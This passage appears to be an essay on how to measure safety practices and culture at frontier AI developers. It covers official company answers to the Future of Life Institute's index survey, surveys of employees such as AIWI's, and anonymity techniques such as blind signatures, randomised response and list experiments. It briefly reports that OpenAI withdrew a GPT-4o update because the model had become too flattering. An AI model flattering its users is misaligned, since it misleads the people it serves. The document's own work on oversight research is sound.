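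The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined process safety, which means preventing accidents such as explosions in the plant rather than everyday injuries to workers. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reported the panel's conclusion that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety at its five US refineries. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident doesn't necessarily mean a plant is safe and can make people complacent.

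Safety culture, unlike a grievance procedure or an HR budget, can vary within a single workplace. Managers, operators and contractors at the same refinery work under different conditions. An operator knows whether her supervisor backs her when she wants to shut a unit down, while a contractor there for a month's maintenance may know mainly that his firm wants another contract. If a manager says people feel free to stop work and the contractor says they don't, they may both be describing the people around them correctly, and the manager is wrong only if he claims to speak for the contractor.

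A gap between groups in a culture survey is often the main finding, and averaging hides it. Suppose 90% of managers and 50% of operators say they could stop unsafe work. A sample of 50 managers and 450 operators gives an overall figure of 54%. If the next survey samples 100 managers and 400 operators, the figure rises to 58%, although nobody has changed their mind. (These numbers are hypothetical, not BP's.) Reporting each group separately avoids this distortion and shows which groups report problems.

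A culture survey needs more than one way to check its answers. If operators at a refinery said maintenance was overdue and managers said it was up to date, investigators with access to the records could look at the work orders. If the orders supported the managers, the operators would be wrong about the maintenance, but their distrust would still be worth explaining. Rodriguez et al. later sought information from safety personnel and decision makers in the chemical industry, who are well placed to know whether a company has rewritten its procedures but less well placed to know whether an operator now feels able to stop a unit.

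AI companies differ from refineries in ways that affect such comparisons. A refinery operator works near the hazard and may notice a leak before anyone reports it. Much of the harm from a model would fall on people outside the company, so an engineer's impression that things are safe is weaker evidence than an operator's. Contractors who label training data may work for another firm, perhaps in another country, and share no building or chat channel with the developer's staff. The two groups' experiences could therefore differ more than at a refinery, and a survey of staff alone would miss the difference. Access is also more limited, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

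### Experts and the people they describe

Researchers have also compared outside experts with people who have direct experience of petty corruption, such as an official demanding a bribe for a routine service. *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2010) used surveys from eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa, in which more than 35,000 people answered questions about their own experience with officials. In a parallel "mirror survey", 350 experts gave their view of the same matters.

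The experts consistently overestimated how common petty corruption was, and their ranking of the countries did not correlate with the one based on people's experience. The second error is worse for anyone comparing countries or companies, because a researcher could correct a uniform overestimate, such as a doubling of every figure, without changing the ranking.

*Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2006), the longer French version of the study, adds that the experts' errors were largest for countries that scored poorly in the international corruption databases. The experts tended to rank countries according to their own political preferences and shared a consistent but mistaken idea of how "Africa works". They greatly overestimated how much the population tolerated corruption.

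Yet the experts' views did match the international databases, which themselves rest mainly on expert opinion. According to Innovations Report's *Reliability of corruption indicators in relation to development aid*, the experts could have already known the rankings, or experts in general could see things the same way. In either case, the match is poor evidence of accuracy. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud point out that people had come to trust the databases partly because different sources agreed and partly because everybody used them, but neither reason proves a link with the actual level of corruption.

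The gap between the experts' estimates and the household figures reflects, in a sense, both error and the different lives of the two groups. The experts may have known little about the daily life of ordinary and especially poor people, and a senior civil servant who wants a permit probably has a different experience from a street trader. But the experts were judging how often other people met with corruption, so their lack of contact produced errors about a fact. The household figures have weaknesses too. *'Fear of the State' in governance surveys?* (Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2019) addresses the concern that sensitive answers may be unreliable when a government body collects them. If people hid the bribes they paid, the experts' overestimate would be smaller than it looks. Fear could explain the experts' wrong ranking of the countries as well only if it were much stronger in some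 of them than in others, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

The study covers only petty corruption because a survey of the population can measure it. Embezzlement from the state budget and bribes for public contracts are much harder to measure this way, since few people witness them. A similar limit applies at an AI company. Hundreds of engineers could report whether they skipped an approval step in the past month, but only a handful of people, and no users, would know whether the chief executive overruled the safety team before a launch.

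Outside experts may rate developers by reputation rather than by what they have observed. Suppose 40 AI policy researchers rate developers on their internal safety culture, and their ranking closely follows the latest published index. If the researchers have all read the index, their ratings add little new information and are weak confirmation of it. A company with good publications and a bad working climate could rank first in both. Asking experts what they have seen themselves, and setting aside ratings based on reading, is more informative.

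### The missing comparison inside a frontier developer

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked different groups inside one frontier developer the same factual questions about a safety practice and compared their answers. Schuett and colleagues compared groups, but only on what labs should do. We therefore don't know how much more favourable, if at all, a developer's official response typically is than its engineers' answers, and any figure borrowed from banks or refineries would be a guess.

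The comparison could be small. An outside evaluator with temporary access to a developer could write ten questions about dated events, such as whether the company logged a given model's internal use on 1 June. She could put them separately to the official contact, the two or three people responsible for each practice and perhaps 30 other employees before checking the logs. She could then count how often each group was right, how often it said "don't know" and whether its mistakes made the company look better or worse. She could not estimate how much developers differ from a single company.

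## Official answers from the companies

If a frontier developer replies to a researcher, the reply will normally be an official one. The best-documented example is the company survey behind the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute publishes both the questions and the answers, so anyone can trace how an answer was used in grading.

### From the email to the grade

The Future of Life Institute emailed the survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026. On its summary page, the institute says it wanted to address "specific transparency gaps", such as how companies protect whistleblowers. Each company received a personal link that the recipient could share with colleagues, and the website saved their progress. Most questions are multiple choice, often with a box for explanations. The institute told companies to choose the answer that best fits their current practice and to skip any question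 that would be "difficult/inconvenient" to answer. It also told them to leave out confidential information, because it plans to publish every response in full. On 3 June, a panel of outside experts received the responses and sheets of public evidence, which also included the relevant survey answers. The experts graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment, and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

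When a company answers through a shared link, the respondent is a group of people whom nobody outside the company can identify. The survey has no questions about who supplied an answer or how they know it. An engineer who took part in an emergency drill and a policy officer who read about one in a plan would therefore tick the same box.

Rivals, journalists and regulators will read the published answers, so lawyers and communications staff have good reason to check them first. The institute doesn't report who approved each answer, but the wording gives some clues about who wrote them. One of OpenAI's whistleblowing answers includes the phrase "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded" and cites "relevant law". Another explains when the company can technically avoid storing outside testers' data. A lawyer probably wrote the sentence about the law but would have needed an engineer's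 help with the one about data. It is safest to read such a response as a statement that several departments could accept, which won't include any doubts an individual engineer had.

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Because the index grades companies, they have another reason to answer carefully and to tick the most favourable box they can defend. OpenAI also used the final text box, meant for clarifications and additional information, to describe its mental health evaluations, a $2 million research grant programme and its policy proposals.

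### Who answered and who did not

| Edition | Responses | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 of 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 | xAI, Google DeepMind and three others |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

The row for July 2025 comes from the Future of Life Institute's own record, and the total for December comes from Fortune (2025). The names for December are inferred. The institute said in 2026 that xAI had failed to respond for the first time since the index began, so xAI must have answered in December. Google DeepMind must have answered in December too, because in 2026 it skipped the whistleblowing questions by ticking "No changes since last year", and it had sent nothing in July 2025.

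Announcing the December edition for the institute, Cumming (2025) wrote that five companies had taken part "for the first time". He probably meant that the number had never reached five before, not that all five were new, since xAI had already answered in July. The total was five again in 2026, but xAI had dropped out, so at least one of the five had not answered in December. Comparing the December and 2026 answers therefore means comparing partly different groups of companies.

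All five companies that answered in 2026 got higher overall scores than the four that didn't. The averages were 1.83 and 0.58, on a scale that runs up to 4.3. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them. The answers may have given the graders evidence they would otherwise have lacked, or the graders may have rewarded companies for answering at all. The scores don't show which of these explanations are right. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in the edition in which it stopped answering, but graders also criticised it over reports that people had used its model, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

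With only nine companies, four missing responses leave a wide range of possible results. Four of the five respondents said they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model, while Z.ai said it had not. The share among all nine could range from 44%, if none of the four nonrespondents commissioned such tests, to 89%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the low figure, because the institute found no public mention of such tests by Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, and xAI's documentation for its model did not specify any. However, a company could commission tests without publishing the fact.

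The institute also counts participation itself as evidence. "Survey engagement" is one of the index's 37 indicators and one of ten in the domain on information sharing. If graders gave the ten equal weight, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points. That would be enough to put Z.ai (0.88), which answered, ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.87), which didn't, but it would not have moved any other respondent ahead of a company that didn't answer.

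There is a good argument for this indicator, since a company could otherwise avoid awkward questions without penalty. But it measures openness, which is weak evidence of whether a company monitors its models. The evidence sheet also records only that a company responded, so the entry is the same whether the company answers every question or skips most of them. Graders can look at the full responses, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI for engaging "comprehensively" with the survey. Even so, the indicator gives companies more reason to respond than to answer the hard questions.

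For example, the institute asked whether outside tests end before or after staff start to use a model widely. Of the four companies that had reported outside tests, OpenAI answered "after", Meta answered "before", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier, but made no such recommendation to the two companies that had skipped the question. Its discussion of the results also says that only OpenAI disclosed the order, which omits Meta's favourable answer.

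OpenAI's missing answers didn't visibly lower its grade for risk assessment, which was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. A policy officer who compares the three might decide to leave the question blank next time. The evidence sheets record the missing answers as "not specified", but the institute could make skipping questions less tempting if its summary, which is the part most people read, also named the companies that did so.

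### What the answers are worth

Some official answers contain facts that outsiders could hardly have found. The institute asked each company whether the released version of its latest flagship model was the same one that had gone through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind said no. It said that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests by fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small set of examples), and that the summary in the model card, a document that developers publish with a model, did not mention them. Official representatives have no first-hand knowledge of such changes, so presumably someone asked a colleague on the right team.

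Google DeepMind's written explanation is more reliable than the box it ticked. It chose the option for companies that had described all later changes in the model's documentation, but its own text contradicts this for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To justify the choice, it pointed to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship model under its safety framework. Yet it answered the questions on outside testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who codes only the boxes would record that Google DeepMind documents such changes and miss that it didn't do so for its latest release. "Very minor" is also the company's own judgement. A follow-up question could ask when the last change was made and which tests staff repeated afterwards.

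The companies' answers on safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company measures itself against its own document, and a company that promises less can finish sooner. Google DeepMind said that it had "fully implemented" its framework, Anthropic and Meta said "substantially implemented", OpenAI said that implementation was in progress, and Z.ai had not published a framework. Yet the graders gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and OpenAI a C+. They criticised Google DeepMind's for unclear decision-making authority and for having no audit mechanism, but a company can fully implement a framework that doesn't require audits.

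Google DeepMind had last updated its framework on 17 April 2026, three days before the survey went out, and it reported full implementation within seven weeks. OpenAI's framework was already a year old. Google DeepMind may have carried over most of its framework from an earlier version, but the two companies may also mean different things by "implemented". Google DeepMind added that it had in place everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected". Under this wording, the company does not need to have a safeguard against a danger that no model yet poses.

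The institute asked companies that chose "substantially" to say what was missing and when they expected to finish. Anthropic's and Meta's printed answers contain neither. The evidence sheet lists Google DeepMind's framework as "in progress" but doesn't explain why this differs from the company's answer. It would be better to pick one promise from each framework and ask when staff last carried it out, and for which model.

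Counting ticked boxes can also favor the response that is hardest to check. When the institute asked about emergency preparations, Z.ai ticked all five elements on the list, including a full live drill in the past twelve months, but gave no dates or documents. OpenAI ticked none. It wrote instead that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the update made the model too flattering, and it linked to its public account of the episode. It did not mention a drill. Counting ticks would put Z.ai far ahead, although OpenAI described a real event that outsiders can at least partly check. Z.ai may well have held its drill, and a researcher could find out by asking for the date and then talking to two people who took part.

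### Errors between the form and the report

The 2026 report prints the five companies' answers side by side, and two seem to be in the wrong column. Google DeepMind's explanation about Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in its own column and again, apparently, in OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't make Gemini, so this must be a copying error, and OpenAI's real answer is missing from the table. An answer about who oversees whistleblowing begins "Meta maintains" but seems to be in Anthropic's column. If the report also swapped Meta and Anthropic in other rows, readers could credit one with the other's policies. Printed answers are therefore worth checking against the companies' original responses, which the institute links to and which are safer to cite.

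The questionnaire was also out of date. Its questions are about each company's most capable public model, but it lists GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind. The companies answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list has no entry for Mistral, which joined the index in 2026, so the institute probably copied it from the previous edition. Google DeepMind labelled several of its answers with the model's name. Z.ai said only that it had commissioned no outside tests, without naming a model, so its answer could refer to GLM-4.6, which is on the list, or to GLM-5, under which the evidence sheet files the answer.

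A survey team could catch most of these mistakes by sending each company a proof of its answers before publication. The team should let companies correct transcription errors, but the published survey should identify any substantive changes. Otherwise, a company could use the proof to withdraw an answer that looks bad next to its rivals'.

### When silence is a result in itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also gets some of its information from companies. Its researchers score developers on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, for instance about their training data. For the 2024 edition, all 14 developers in the index supplied reports on themselves, which the researchers scored. For the December 2025 edition, some companies again prepared reports, and the researchers compiled information from public sources for the rest.

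Companies that don't reply are much less of a problem when a survey scores disclosure than when it scores practice. A developer that publishes nothing about its training data should score zero for disclosing it, whether or not it replies. But a developer that doesn't say whether it logs internal use might log everything or nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

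Nonresponse can still distort a transparency score over time. In the 2024 round, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items. A company that doesn't prepare a report has less reason to make such disclosures. Part of the 18-point fall may therefore reflect a change in who wrote the reports, as well as the change in criteria.

One limitation of the method is that a point shows only that a developer has said something about its training data, not that the statement is true. This hardly matters for measuring how open companies are, but a study of safety practices mainly needs to know whether the statements are true.

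### The case for asking the company

The company is the best respondent for some facts. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. An engineer could say only that she had never seen such a policy, whereas the company can speak for all its departments. The answer is also more believable because it was unflattering.

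Official respondents also have access to records. An employee answering from memory at home can't look up when a model reached most teams, but a company can ask the people who control access to the model. Companies had time to do this in the six weeks between the email and the grading, but they may not have done so. Asking respondents which record each answer comes from would at least show when nobody had checked.

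A company, unlike an anonymous employee, is also accountable for its official answers. The institute publishes them under the company's name, so former staff can contradict them. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their own safety frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claims "full implementation" therefore takes some legal risk. The law deters false dates better than vague phrases, because it would be difficult to prove that "substantially" or "very minor" was false. Careful lawyers may respond by making answers vaguer.

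The institute calls its inability to verify companies' claims "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Official answers can still give later investigators specific claims to test. When the institute asked what level of safety testing OpenAI requires before broad internal use, the company chose "Other" and did not name a level, but it said that its monitoring system runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and has access to each agent's full conversation history. An outside evaluator with embedded access could ask for a list of the coding agents that ran on a given day and compare it with the monitoring records to find out which ones OpenAI did not consider "standard".

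## Employees as respondents

The main reason to survey employees is that they may know details that official answers seldom include. For example, an OpenAI engineer who runs a coding agent that the company doesn't class as "standard" may know whether anyone monitors it and, if not, why.

### What staff know and what their company keeps from them

If a developer requires someone outside the testing team to approve every safety report before launch, the people who ran the last test can say who approved their report, when, and whether that person had time to read it.

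Staff can also describe time pressure, which is hard to see from outside. An evaluation that took four days looks the same on paper whether the team asked for four days or fifteen. A researcher could ask, "How many working days did you request for your last evaluation, and how many did you get?"

Staff also know whether it feels safe to raise a concern. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff can report concerns anonymously and that technical measures protect their identity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An engineer who knows this may keep quiet, and the company will have no record of her decision.

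Developers keep some projects secret from most of their staff. An engineer outside such a project can't report on its safety tests, and may honestly say that her company tests every model because she doesn't know that an untested one exists. A random sample of staff could easily miss the few people on the project, and any it did reach would probably be under the strictest orders to say nothing. An employee's report that she saw something happen is therefore much stronger evidence than her report that it never happens.

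### Choosing teams and ranks

Questions about workplace climate need a sample from every team and rank, because managers and front-line staff often describe the same company differently. Researchers should invite extra people from small but important teams, such as the safety team, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose a company of 4,000 has 200 safety staff, and 100 of them answer along with 100 other employees. If 60% of the safety staff and 20% of the others say that managers ignore concerns, the raw average is 40%, but weighting the groups by their real size gives 22%.

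Researchers who recruit through friends tend to get too many safety staff without planning to. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers say the group isn't representative. They recruited through their own contacts, mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, and safety teams were over-represented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. The interviews are a good way to hear what worries some insiders, but it would be a mistake to treat the number who hold a view as a survey result.

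### Current or former staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees who report problems at AI companies. It developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University and invited "any employee" of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional second one takes about ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from doing so, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use.

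The eligibility rule is simple, but it leaves some people unsure whether they qualify. It doesn't mention former employees or contractors, and it is unclear whether someone who works on advertising software at Meta is eligible.

Leaving out former staff would lose some of the people most willing to talk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Read literally, AIWI's rule would have excluded Coxon as soon as he left but still admitted his colleagues, who had so far said such things only in private.

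Former employees no longer depend on their manager, but some left because they disagreed with the company, so as a group they are likely to be more critical than those who stayed. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A person who left in March can't say whether the company logged internal use in June. It is best to invite both current and former employees, ask former employees when they left, and report the two groups' answers separately.

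### Reaching people without the employer

Unlike an employer, an outside researcher can't post a survey in the company chat and has to find employees in other ways, such as through contributor lists in technical reports, professional networking sites or introductions from colleagues. Messages should go to personal accounts, because an employer can often read what arrives at a work address.

AIWI recommends using a personal device and a private network, and its survey page shows a code that people can scan with their phone if they have opened the page on a work computer. But by then the employer's network may already have recorded the visit, so the advice would do more good in the invitation.

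It might also help to tell people that they can ignore the invitation without giving a reason. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. An employee who heard about that might well hesitate to open a link from AIWI.

### Confirming employment without names

AIWI wants only staff of the six companies to answer, but doesn't want to know who they are. All its questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so it relies on indirect checks. It uses "verified entry points" that depend on how it recruited people, looks for odd patterns in how they complete the survey, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. It also asks "trivial" questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.

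Good insider questions are hard to write. The answer must not be online, but a new employee has to know it. A contractor or someone who left last month may know it too. A cautious respondent may worry that her confidentiality agreement covers even trivial internal details. If the questions differ by company, answering them reveals the respondent's employer, which the survey let respondents withhold. Still, a few such questions can remove most impostors. With three questions of four options each, someone who guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right, so about five of 300 fake responses would get through.

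The page also appears to contradict itself. Near the top, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but further down it says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". Both statements could be true if the first refers to identifying data, such as IP addresses, and the second to things like the time taken. But some of the people AIWI wants to reach are security engineers, who are likely to notice the conflict and may then doubt the other promises. AIWI could avoid this by listing each item it records, why it records it and when it will delete it.

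Without such metadata, invalid responses would be harder to detect, as an open survey of software developers shows. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) had to find genuine users of AI coding agents among 583 submissions, most of which came through social media posts and referrals. They kept 203 and rejected 380. Of those rejected, 251 failed only because the respondent had finished in under 13 minutes, when pilot participants had typically needed 24. The researchers identified another 43 as duplicates from email addresses and identical written answers. One rejected response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that someone had pasted it from a chatbot. All 251 of the rushed responses came from the open channel, and none from a commercial panel whose members the researchers had filtered by occupation.

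Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a valid response, which probably attracted some of the fakes. A survey of frontier developers can attract people with other motives, such as activists who want to make a company look bad. Recording completion times seems worthwhile as long as respondents know about it, because the times don't identify anyone by themselves. They would be less useful in AIWI's five-minute core survey, where honest and careless respondents may differ by only a minute or two.

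A stronger method splits the work between two organisations and uses a technique from cryptography called a blind signature:

1. The respondent's browser creates a long random code and scrambles it.
2. A verifier, such as a university office, checks her proof of employment and signs the scrambled code without being able to read it.
3. Her browser unscrambles the code, and the signature remains valid.
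4. She submits the code with her answers. The survey team checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the code before.

The verifier knows who received a code but does not see the answers, which go to the survey team without names. Even if the two organisations compared their files, the codes would not connect a name with an answer. The timing could, if one person got a code at 10:00 and the only response of the day arrived at 10:05, so respondents should wait a few days before answering. The main weakness is that the verifier has a list of people who may have taken part, which a court might order it to hand over. It should delete each name as soon as it has issued the code.

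Interviews also risk revealing who the respondents are. AIWI offers interviews over an encrypted service and explains how to book under an alternative email address. It suggests that Gmail users add "+survey" to their username, but this doesn't hide their identity, because the address still contains the username. It also suggests Apple's "Hide My Email" feature, which generates a random address.

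Searches in early November 2026 found no published results from the AIWI survey. AIWI says it will publish a report but won't compare or rank companies, so slanting answers for or against an employer would achieve nothing. That should make the answers more honest, but it also means the report won't show which companies have problems.

### How small a group to report

Even anonymous answers can identify people once a researcher breaks the results down by team or rank. A result for "security managers at xAI who joined in 2023" may describe one person. A reasonable rule is to report results only for groups of at least ten respondents, though the exact number is a matter of judgement.

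The rule fails if readers can work out the missing group by subtraction. Suppose 46 people at one company respond, and 12 say that a manager pressed them to shorten a test. The report gives figures for three teams:

| Team | Respondents | Reported pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 15 | 3 |
| Product | 14 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 13 | 3 |
| Evaluation | withheld | withheld |
| Whole company | 46 | 12 |

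Anyone can calculate from the published results that all four respondents from the evaluation team reported pressure. If their manager knows who took part, he now knows that each of them reported it. The researcher should have combined the team's results with another team's before publishing. A result of 0% or 100% can also expose people in larger groups, because it reveals how every respondent answered.

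Quotations can also identify respondents, because a colleague may recognise a phrase that someone uses in every meeting. It is safer to paraphrase or to ask respondents which sentences they agree to have published.

### Surveys run by the employer

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI model. The survey was about productivity, not safety, but it illustrates the advantages and drawbacks of having an employer, rather than outsiders, survey employees.

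Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels. It also picked 20 teams from the organisational chart and messaged five to ten people in each, 207 in all, of whom 64 replied. It then interviewed the first 53 people to accept. Outside researchers don't have the chart, so they would find it hard to draw such a balanced sample.

Anthropic could also compare employees' answers with its own records. Respondents said Claude had raised their productivity by 50% on average, and the company had seen a 67% increase in the number of code changes each engineer completed per day. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool. Such checks matter even when respondents have no reason to lie. In a study by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they had taken 19% longer with them.

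Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* were not anonymous. The first item is the respondent's name, and later items cover team and start date. Deleting the names would not have helped much, since a start date often identifies one person in a small team. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous, and it recommends anonymous data collection for future research.

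The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The productivity question had one option for respondents who got less done with Claude and six for those who got more done, from "0–20% more" to "more than 100%". People sometimes take the middle of a scale as a hint about what is normal, and here the middle was a clear improvement.

Anthropic also asked staff what share of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude. More than half said 20% or less. Anthropic notes that some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. That difference would be crucial in a safety survey, so it would be better to ask, "Of the last five code changes that Claude wrote for you, how many did you accept without reading?"

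Some respondents voiced worries under their own names, for instance that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude, so a survey by the employer doesn't produce only praise. But it is easier to tell your employer that your skills are slipping than that your manager asked you to skip a test, so someone outside the company should handle questions about managers.

The employer also decides what becomes public. Anthropic published its questions and the weaknesses of its method, which makes the results much easier to judge. Another company could run a survey, dislike the results and never mention it. Published company surveys may therefore give too favourable a picture overall, even if each is accurate. A company could reduce this doubt by announcing a survey in advance and promising to publish the results whatever they are.

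### Which way the answers lean

Fear of retaliation makes staff report fewer problems, and it probably silences those with the most to report. The fear has some basis. Of the six named whistleblowers AIWI followed, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability and one still has the same job, but one won in court and can't find work. Many insiders now prefer to stay anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. According to AIWI, that is more than the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

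It is harder to say how common this fear is. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who had kept quiet only about an inflated sales claim would also count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common the fear is among those staff, but it suggests which fears to ask about.

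Whistleblowing policies might reassure some respondents, but some policies protect fewer people than respondents might assume. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey listed six groups that a policy could protect from retaliation. OpenAI ticked current employees, contractors, research collaborators, people who help whistleblowers, and suppliers with access to its systems, but not former employees. Anthropic and Meta apparently ticked all six groups. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the section, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year, but Z.ai had also declined to answer then (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In 2025, xAI told the institute that its policy applied only to its own employees.

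These whistleblowing policies protect people who take a concern to certain recipients, such as the board, the legal department or a regulator. OpenAI ticked the box for "full" protection of outside disclosures, but its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. Academics running surveys are not among the listed recipients, so they should not tell respondents that their company's whistleblowing policy covers their answers.

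Confidentiality terms mainly limit how much detail employees can give. OpenAI said that confidentiality clauses in its agreements could affect some public disclosures, with exceptions for internal reports and disclosures to regulators. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that Google DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legal limits on what they may say. An employee who respects such limits can repeat only what her company has published. Since companies publicise their successes more readily than their failures, her answers will probably sound too favourable. A regulator who asked the same questions could get fuller answers because of the usual exceptions.

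Equity also encourages favourable answers. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go public within the next year, and employees who own shares will gain if investors think the company is well run. Former employees often own shares too. The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep the equity they had earned. An anonymous survey that doesn't rank companies is unlikely to move a share price, so the direct incentive may be small. But people whose savings depend on a company may find it easier to believe that the company is careful. A researcher could ask respondents whether they own shares and compare the answers of those who do and don't. This would work best among former staff, because almost all current staff may own some.

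Whistleblower rewards can also keep people quiet. The US Department of Justice pays some whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers if they report misconduct that the government didn't know about. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, warns that this makes staff more likely to go to the department without telling their employer first. For the same reason, someone with serious evidence might not want to mention it in a survey.

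Loyalty can bias employees' answers in either direction. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade Research that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks, so people who stay may think well of their own team. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But some employees are also loyal to a cause. According to the Irish Times, some AI workers have been urging top executives to pause development. A survey that showed poor safety practices would help their case, so they may describe those practices as worse than they are.

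Most of these pressures make companies look better, so a survey of staff is more likely to understate problems than to exaggerate them, unless it reaches mainly campaigners. Asking respondents to describe specific events instead of giving ratings helps in both cases, because it is harder to invent a skipped test with a date and a model name than to give a harsh rating.

### Hiding individual answers from the researcher

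A promise of anonymity works only if people trust the researcher. Two survey methods depend less on trust, because nobody can tell from a response what the respondent experienced. Suppose that, at a large developer, 20% of staff saw a colleague skip a required safety test in the past year, and a researcher wants to estimate this share.

With randomised response, each person secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 tick "yes" and those who roll a 6 tick "no", whatever they have seen. Everyone else answers truthfully. If 20% of employees have seen what the question asks about, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6 × 20%) = 30%. The researcher, who sees only the 30%, can calculate the true share: (30% − 16.7%) ÷ 4/6 = 20%. If a manager found out that an employee had ticked "yes", there would still be a 44% chance that the employee had seen nothing and had rolled a 1.

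In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I changed desks this year". The other reads the same four plus "I saw a colleague skip a required safety test". Respondents report only how many statements are true for them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means the extra statement is true for about 20% of respondents.

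Both methods add noise, so the researcher needs more respondents to compensate. The table shows how many the researcher needs for a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true share) of four percentage points. The calculation for the list experiment is based on the assumption that the number of harmless statements that apply to a respondent has a variance of 0.64 and is unrelated to whether the sensitive statement applies.

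| Method | Variance of the estimate with *n* respondents | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 0.2 × 0.8 / *n* = 0.16/*n* | 100 |
| Randomised response | 0.3 × 0.7 / (4/6)² / *n* ≈ 0.47/*n* | about 295 |
| List experiment | 2 × (0.64 + 0.80) / *n* = 2.88/*n* | 1,800 |

The direct question does best only because the table assumes honest answers. If half of those who saw a skipped test deny it, a direct question will give about 10% instead of 20%, however many people answer. With 132 respondents, the number in Anthropic's survey, the direct question's typical total error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for randomised response and 15 for the list experiment. The list experiment would need about 280 respondents to match the direct question. For a survey of one AI company, randomised response therefore looks like the better choice, if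 people follow the instructions.

In a randomized response survey, an engineer who has seen nothing may refuse to tick "yes" when the die roll requires it, which makes the estimate too low. List experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements are true for them, are easier to follow. But if all five statements on a list are true for someone, her answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. The researcher can make this rare by including a statement that applies to almost nobody.

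Both methods are suited to finding out how common a problem is across a whole workforce. They don't show which test someone skipped or when, and they would be useless with a group as small as the eight people who run the logging.

### Why the signatures on an open letter are not a sample

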